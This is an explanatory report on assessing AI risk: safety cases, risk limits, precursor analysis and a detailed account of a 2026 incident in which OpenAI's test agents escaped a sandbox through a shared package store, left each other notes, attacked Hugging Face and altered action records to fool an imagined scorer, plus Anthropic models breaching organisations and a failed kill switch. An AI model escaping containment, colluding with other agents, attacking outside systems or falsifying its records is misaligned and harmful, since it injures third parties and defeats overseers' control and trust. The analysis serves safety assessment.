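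Leaving the likelihood out is defensible. A company can test a model's abilities before release, but the chance of a disaster also depends on attackers and defenders it doesn't control. Attempts to model AI-assisted cyberattacks could produce estimates that differ by a factor of ten for the same scenario. A precise limit that nobody could check might only encourage companies to produce estimates just below it.

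Even so, "sufficiently minimized" is too vague to constrain anyone. A company under commercial pressure can accept a little more risk each time without breaking its own rule. A rough limit, such as less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an incident that kills more than 50 people, would at least let an outsider object that the company's evidence doesn't show the risk is below that limit.

OpenAI has since proposed limits that all developers would share. According to InfoCom's Greek report on the proposal, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's leaders want to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise that limit as confidence in safety techniques grows. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before any model crossed a threshold. At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people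 can still monitor the model.

The proposed measure combines *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values. Limits based on these measures would still restrict ability rather than harm, and the proposal leaves open how to enforce them.

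### Who sets the limit

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) goes further on method than the company frameworks do. The code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names the same four severe risks as OpenAI.

For each of these risks, a developer that signs the code must build a risk model, which describes the ways its AI model could cause the harm. It must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words. Before going ahead, it must decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has already defined and justified. Those criteria must include measurable risk tiers with a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again.

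This is an improvement because it requires developers to connect what a model can do to the harm it could cause, which capability thresholds leave out. But the developer still chooses what level of risk is acceptable. Tiers based on capability alone meet the requirement, so a company could comply without stating how many deaths, or what chance of them, it would tolerate.

British MPs have objected to this arrangement. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, the first being that it doesn't define acceptable harms or risk thresholds. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers told the committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different thresholds and judge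 for themselves whether they have met them.

The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, because ministers answer to Parliament. The government's AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate new regulator would enforce the limits and could delay a release or pause risky training. The committee also thinks the public is entitled to know who sets the limits, what evidence they use, and what right there is to challenge the limits.

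That division of work seems right. Engineers can estimate that a design delays 0.24 calls a year, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide whether a town should accept this. Ministers may choose badly, or use wording as vague as the companies' own. The government is also free to ignore these recommendations.

### A small safety case

Once there is a limit on risk, someone has to argue that the system meets it. This argument is called a safety case, and the British nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using safety cases for the most advanced models. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so a safety case can be only as definite as the limit that defines unacceptable risk.

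Suppose the emergency service has bought the better speech-to-text software and the audio check. Its main claim might be that wrong ranks will delay fewer than one life-threatening call a year, as long as calls are in English or Spanish and come in at no more than 40 an hour. Three smaller claims support it, each with evidence invented for this example.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument: why the evidence supports the claim | Doubt that could defeat it |
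|---|---|---|---|
| The model ranks about 32 life-threatening calls a year too low, and eight of these have lost their key words | Ambulance crews' reports on last year's 2,000 life-threatening calls | Crews see how ill each patient is, and next year's callers will resemble last year's | Phone assistants have started to make calls |
| The text check catches the other 24, and the audio check misses 15% of the eight | Tests on errors the model really made | The audio check doesn't use the text, so lost words don't affect it | A bad line may spoil the sound as well as the text |
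| Dispatchers correct 80% of the errors that get past both checks | 520 old calls planted in the queue over a year | Dispatchers can't tell planted calls from real ones | Some dispatchers may have learned to recognise them |

If all three claims hold, wrong ranks delay 0.24 calls a year. The doubt about bad lines could defeat the case by itself. A line too noisy for the speech-to-text software may also be too noisy for the audio check and for a dispatcher who plays the recording. If the audio check missed half of the eight errors and dispatchers failed to correct 60% of those, wrong ranks would delay 8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.4 calls a year. Before release, the service should test the audio check on calls that lost their key words.

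The argument is the easiest part to leave out, because the evidence often seems sufficient without it. The service once relied on a test that used planted errors to evaluate its text check. If someone had been required to write down the assumption that planted errors resemble the model's real ones, they might have noticed that it was false.

The main claim covers only delays caused by wrong ranks, so it would remain true even if ten patients a year got worse unnoticed while they waited. A reviewer should compare the claim with the list of hazards before looking at any evidence.

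### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had completed the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence less than two years earlier, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for over 30 years, and saw their job as documenting this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and didn't make this clear to its customer when it handed over the work. QinetiQ approved the result without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful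 safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

Three organisations contributed to the safety case, and each was supposed to check the others, but they shared an assumption that none of them had much reason to question. The safety case may have been worse than none at all, because it could reassure people who might otherwise have worried about the hot pipe.

Thirty years of flying was weak evidence in any case, because engineers added the air-to-air refuelling equipment during the 1980s and much of the record predates it. A supplier who cites a model's long record without mentioning its last three updates is making the same mistake.

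### Paper safety in AI

Safety engineers call this kind of exercise "paper safety". Feakins, Habli and Morgan warn in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety cases for advanced AI may be heading the same way. They mainly object that AI researchers took the name and general idea from other industries but left out much of the method.

In aviation and nuclear power, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Researchers writing about AI mostly concentrate on release, and they typically argue that the developer has tested the finished model and found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For AI, such decisions might include removing dangerous material from the training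 data or avoiding designs that make the model's reasoning harder to read.

Feakins and colleagues also find technical mistakes. In one published outline, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Another paper implies that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think the opposite is more plausible, because people understand the most capable systems least and depend more on the care of those who run them. The Nimrod case supports this view.

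Their criticism has a limit, because an aircraft designer can calculate how a thicker wing will behave, while the developer of a language model often can't tell what a change in training will do until the model exists. Good early decisions are therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a wing. The safety argument has to rely more on late tests, but it should still include the early decisions.

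The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people think less clearly, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. An author who has to defend a conclusion tends to find reasons for it. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That is how a safety case should work, but the Nimrod's was also supposed to work that way and did not.

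One possible remedy is a *risk case*, in which a second team argues that the system is too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that bodies such as the Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected them. Whatever the term originally meant, having a team argue against release seems sensible when everyone else wants to go ahead.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

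In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls for developers to make part of the argument earlier, by writing structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. A model that breaks out of its test environment during such a run can do harm before anyone has decided to release it.

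The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main safeguards. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks. They should also track how often it recognises tests, and set a level at which training stops. The programs that grade its work shouldn't see its written reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to hide its intentions there. Developers should also use partly trained models to attack their own closed environments and find the gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions.

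*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) reports that the guidelines also call for several senior people, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review the safety case, each with the power to veto a run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alarm in time, the run should pause automatically. The managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the work seriously, but also to make the case look better than it is.

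OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. If a model's safety case is less rigorous than a reactor's, it can't justify the same confidence, so the developer needs wider safety margins or tighter limits on what the model can access.

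The guidelines also cover only training, not use inside the company or by the public. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. This partly answers the complaint about safety cases that begin at release. Outsiders can't yet judge from a description of the process how good the new safety cases are.

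### A test for reviewers

A reviewer at the emergency service should block the release of a new version if any of these is true:

- The estimate exceeds the limit that the service set beforehand, or the assessors can't say whether it does.
- One cause defeats every safeguard against a life-threatening call waiting too long.
- A hazard that could kill someone is still "open", with no decision and nobody responsible for it.
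- The evidence comes from a different version, or from conditions outside those in the claim.
- Staff would have no way to notice a serious failure in use, or no way to switch back.

Other findings can wait if someone takes responsibility for them and agrees to a date for resolving them. If every open question blocked release, people would mostly learn to close questions quickly. On the Nimrod, for example, little was needed to close a hazard.

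The person with authority to block a release shouldn't depend on it going ahead. At the emergency service, this might be the medical director, but not the manager who bought the software. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal safety group only makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can approve or reject, while a board committee provides oversight. The vetoes in the training guidelines are stronger. Still, vetoes held by several people with the same employer and deadline may fail together, like other safeguards that share a cause of failure. It is also worth asking how often anyone has used a veto.

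A reviewer can often tell when the safety argument was written after the decision. The service may have signed the contract or announced the launch before the assessors had finished. The risk limit may have changed after the estimate arrived, or it may be just above the estimate for no stated reason. The team may have closed 30 hazards in the last week, or the document may contain only minor doubts. The reviewer should also ask what the safety case changed. If it didn't change the design, the conditions of use or the release date, the service had probably already decided, because a first design is rarely good enough to need no changes.

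None of these signs proves that the system is unsafe. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case believed their conclusion, and a hurried author may happen to be right. But a reviewer who sees these signs has to treat the document as a list of claims to check, starting with the test results and the crews' reports. She can also ask the author which result would have stopped the release. For the invented safety case, a good answer would be an audio check that missed more than half of the calls with lost key words.

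## Revising the assessment after warnings and incidents

The emergency service's safety case estimates 0.24 delays a year from wrong ranks, or about one every four years. If that estimate is wrong, the service could wait years for enough delays to reveal the error. It can learn sooner from *precursors*, events that did little or no harm but completed part of a harmful scenario.

Suppose a caller whispers, the transcript omits the key words, the model ranks the call as low priority, and both automated checks miss the error. The dispatcher plays the recording, hears "can't breathe" and sends an ambulance at once. Although a manager could fairly say that the system worked, it was down to its last safeguard, which fails one time in five by the service's own figures.

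### How to use a precursor

Assessors start by finding the scenario that the event belongs to. If none fits, the list of hazards has a gap that they should fill. They then work out which safeguards failed and which remained. The dispatcher counts as a safeguard if the rules require him to play recordings. If he played this recording only because the queue was short, the patient was lucky, and the assessors should record that no safeguard remained.

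Next they re-estimate the risk. About 1.2 calls a year should get past both checks, going by the figures in the safety case, so one such call is no surprise. Three such calls in three months would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The bad lines mentioned in the safety case are a likely cause, and they could raise the delays to 2.4 a year, well above the limit of one.

Some precursors require only a revised estimate. But if the audio check fails on the same calls as the text check, a key assumption behind the release was false, and the service should stop relying on the audio check until it has a new argument for doing so. The service must keep answering calls, so dispatchers would have to play every recording in the meantime. Stopping a test of an AI model is much easier, because no patient is waiting for the result.

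### The nuclear regulator's programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the best-known system for analysing precursors. In 1978 a committee that had reviewed an early study of reactor risk recommended analysing precursors with the same methods used for imagined accidents. The NRC started its programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

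NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Plant operators send the regulator reports of certain events, and a national laboratory screens out about 85% of them. In 2024, 24 of the 165 reports went on to analysis, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Analysts enter the failures that occurred into a risk model of the plant and calculate the chance that the event would have led to reactor core damage. An event generally counts as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a *significant* precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

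When equipment was out of order but nothing else went wrong, the analysts instead calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The emergency service could do the same if it discovered that its audio check had been off for three months. Without that check, it would expect 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 delays a year instead of 0.24. Three months would therefore add about 0.34 expected delays, even if every patient happened to get an ambulance in time.

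Several features of the programme are worth copying. Analysts consider all the faults present at the time together, along with any equipment that was off for routine maintenance. They use what they learn to correct the risk models, for example in how the models treat common-cause failures. The NRC's commissioners also wanted this work to stay independent of the staff who license plants. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes a public database of past precursors.

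Other features of the programme would suit AI less well. It doesn't evaluate security-related reports, but an accident with an AI agent may be a break-in. The NRC's earlier screening rules also excluded any component failure that left redundancy intact. That makes sense for one worn pump, but every copy of an AI model has the same faults.

AI developers also rarely have a risk model detailed enough to estimate a one-in-a-million chance. They can still check which safeguards remained, and doing so would have been enough in the summer of 2026.

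### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. The agents could still fetch software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran inside its research environment.

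OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates and events below. The last two columns are inferences from its description of the controls.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the design assumed | What a revision would have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training left each other notes in the package store, and some used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw examples of both. | Agents work alone, and the store only supplies software | Add cooperation between agents to the list of hazards, and close the route before the next run |
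| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board and a way into the network. On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. | Staff who learn of an escape will stop the run | Stop the run until someone could show that the agents were contained |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents made the store unavailable. The next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. | The store is trustworthy | Treat every safeguard that relied on the store as failed |
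| 7 July | Tests resumed after OpenAI had rebuilt the store, removed a shared credential from new runs and blocked the known weak points. | Repairing known faults restores the isolation | Show that agents had no other route out, then start with a small run |
| 11–13 July | Agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. | Monitoring will reveal an escape before it does harm | Make the run stop automatically when an agent reaches an outside system |
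| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. | Earlier alerts had been dealt with | Stop every test that shared the store, and search past runs for the same behaviour |

The decision on 27 June matters most. The responders had learned that the agents could communicate and that they had found a way into the network. Detection had worked, and the remaining safeguards were the decision to stop and whatever defences other companies had. If OpenAI had stopped, it would have lost some test results.

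The responders had reason to stop the test even without knowing what happened to Hugging Face, because the test's safety depended on isolation and they had just found that the agents weren't isolated. This is easier to see now than it was then. OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so the on-call staff had no earlier case to compare it with. The company says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

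By 7 July OpenAI had repaired the faults it knew about, but the assumption was still false. Agents reached the internet again the next day and set up a new message board by a different method. OpenAI had trained some of them during the weeks the old board existed, and rebuilding a server couldn't undo what a model had learned. Responders had found the old board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet know it existed or understand why it mattered.

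Another clue came on 8 May, when an agent tried to get around the network controls because its task depended on files it couldn't reach. OpenAI later found that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An assessor could have asked early on what a persistent agent would do when it had no legitimate way to succeed.

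The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's systems, which the company says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring doesn't seem to have detected the break-in.

### One service behind several safeguards

The package store was partly a safety measure, because it let agents install software without contacting public sites. But many sandboxes connected to the same store, and many runs used the same credential for it. Agents' separation from each other and from the internet therefore depended on one service. When agents learned to misuse it, both safeguards failed together, which is known as a common-cause failure.

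The link between agents also affects how many could get out. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company runs 20,000 agents and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. About two should find one, and the chance that at least one does is 86%. Only those agents get out if all the agents are really separate, but the rest can follow if they can leave each other notes. Testing one agent at a time would reveal almost nothing about this risk.

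Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. About 1,200 found the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

OpenAI removed the package store from this environment once it understood what had happened. It now plans two separate layers of network isolation, one around each sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. A reviewer should ask for a list of everything that both layers rely on, including passwords, administrators and software suppliers. If one administrator account can change both layers, they work more like one layer than two.

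### Two accounts of the same week

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from the company and focused on 7–13 July. They agree with OpenAI about the main events but disagree about motive and the agents' records.

OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject improperly obtained answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. They were apparently mistaken, since OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer.

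If the agents wanted answers, hiding the answers better might remove much of the temptation. But if they wanted to deceive whoever checked their work, the assessor also has to doubt the records that the checkers use.

OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The outside investigators found altered records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they noticed were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler tampering. The two statements may refer to different logs, but an assessor should rely on the more worrying one until someone reconciles them.

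The outside investigation was not fully independent either. OpenAI set the dates in scope, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published text, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and the investigators acknowledge that they can't rule out that it misled them.

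Their remit covered neither the warnings in May nor the quality of OpenAI's response, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the decision on 27 June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also points out that OpenAI didn't publish the exact instructions it gave the agents.

Before the investigators published their findings, METR had called for independent investigations that also look for root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. The investigation at OpenAI covered neither question. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the investigators'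 report wants investigators to have the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary. That seems reasonable for serious incidents, because a company that decides what is investigated can leave out the most awkward questions.

### Later incidents and what has changed

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. This suggests that the hazard comes from this kind of test and not just from OpenAI's package store. Any company that tests its models' hacking skills should list "the test reaches a real system" as a hazard, even if its software is completely different from OpenAI's.

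OpenAI had another failure in September, when a "kill switch" didn't stop a rogue agent. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* mentions it among the incidents that led one employee to leave. As with any other safeguard, assessors need to estimate how often a shutdown control fails, and they can do that only by testing it in regular drills.

The most useful change that OpenAI has announced is that when staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, staff would have been expected to pause it if they were still uncertain after 30 minutes, provided that the alert had counted as severe enough.

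OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company already knew what the monitors had to find, so a fairer trial would use an incident that the monitors' designers hadn't seen.

By December 2026, OpenAI had added the safety cases and the reviews before internal use that it described in November. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports that the heads of several AI companies also promised internal controls and outside analysts after a White House meeting on 29 September. These are mostly commitments and companies' descriptions of their own procedures. An assessor can give them some weight, but should wait for evidence such as the results of shutdown drills before lowering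 a risk estimate.

### Nuclear-style redundancy or gradual release

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency before he left, wrote in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 that the company "has thrived by trial and error", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports. He thinks this approach is no longer good enough. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airlines, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) includes his example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box.

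According to The Straits Times, Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework. He therefore knows the company's procedures well, but his criticism is still one former employee's view.

There is a good case for the approach he criticises, which OpenAI calls *iterative deployment*. A developer releases models in small steps, watches what goes wrong and corrects it before the next step. This can reveal hazards that no assessment listed. Robinson told WBOI that the approach worked well for chatbots. The industries he admires also learned partly from failure. The NRC, for example, created its precursor programme just after a reactor partly melted.

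Learning from small failures works only if they stay small, somebody notices them, and the correction comes before the next step. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through the package store by 26 May and broke into Hugging Face 46 days later, so the company had time to learn from the first failure but didn't. The research model that did most of the damage was never released. Gradual release limits how many customers encounter a fault at once, but it does not protect against a model that escapes during an internal test.

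Redundancy has limits too. A model can escape through an added layer, as the package store shows. AI developers also lack the long failure records that nuclear engineers use. Robinson expects that models may become better at escaping sandboxes than people are at building them. Safety would then depend, he says, on the model wanting to do the right thing, and adding sandboxes can't make it want to.

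The two approaches suit different failures. If the worst plausible result of a step is small and reversible, trying it on a few users is often the best way to learn. The emergency service can introduce a new ranking of broken wrists this way, but it shouldn't use a trial to find out whether it can do without dispatchers. For an agent that can attack other companies' computers, the developer has to put the layers in place before the first run and should still treat every failed layer as a precursor.

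### What incident databases can count

A company sees only its own precursors. Anthropic's tests had been misconfigured since April, and a shared warning in the spring might have led OpenAI to check its own tests. Public databases of AI incidents could spread such warnings. They can show that a type of failure has happened, roughly when it first became known, and how often people have reported it.

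Incident databases can't show how often a failure happens, because many reports are voluntary and most databases don't record how much each system is used. Suppose a database lists 30 incidents for one supplier of emergency software and 10 for another. If the first supplier's software handled 50 million calls and the second's handled 5 million, the second has more than three times as many reported incidents per call. But the second supplier's customers may also report a larger share of their incidents. A rise in reports can mean that a system has become more dangerous or more widely used, or that incidents have become easier to report.

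The NRC avoids much of this problem because it knows how many reactors are running and requires their operators to report certain events. It can calculate a yearly rate of precursors and test whether the rate is changing. AI has no close equivalent, and companies' official filings are a poor substitute. Researchers who looked for 307 AI incidents in such filings found only four. That doesn't prove concealment, since companies write many filings for investors and may consider an incident too small to affect profits. But an assessor can infer almost nothing about a supplier's safety record from the absence of incidents in its filings.

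A useful report would let someone else repeat the precursor analysis by giving the model version, the task, the amount of use over the same period, the safeguards that were active and the ones that failed. It should also record what finally stopped the event. If a dispatcher happened to play the recording, other services that use the same software need to know that before a busy night, when their own dispatchers may not have time to do the same.
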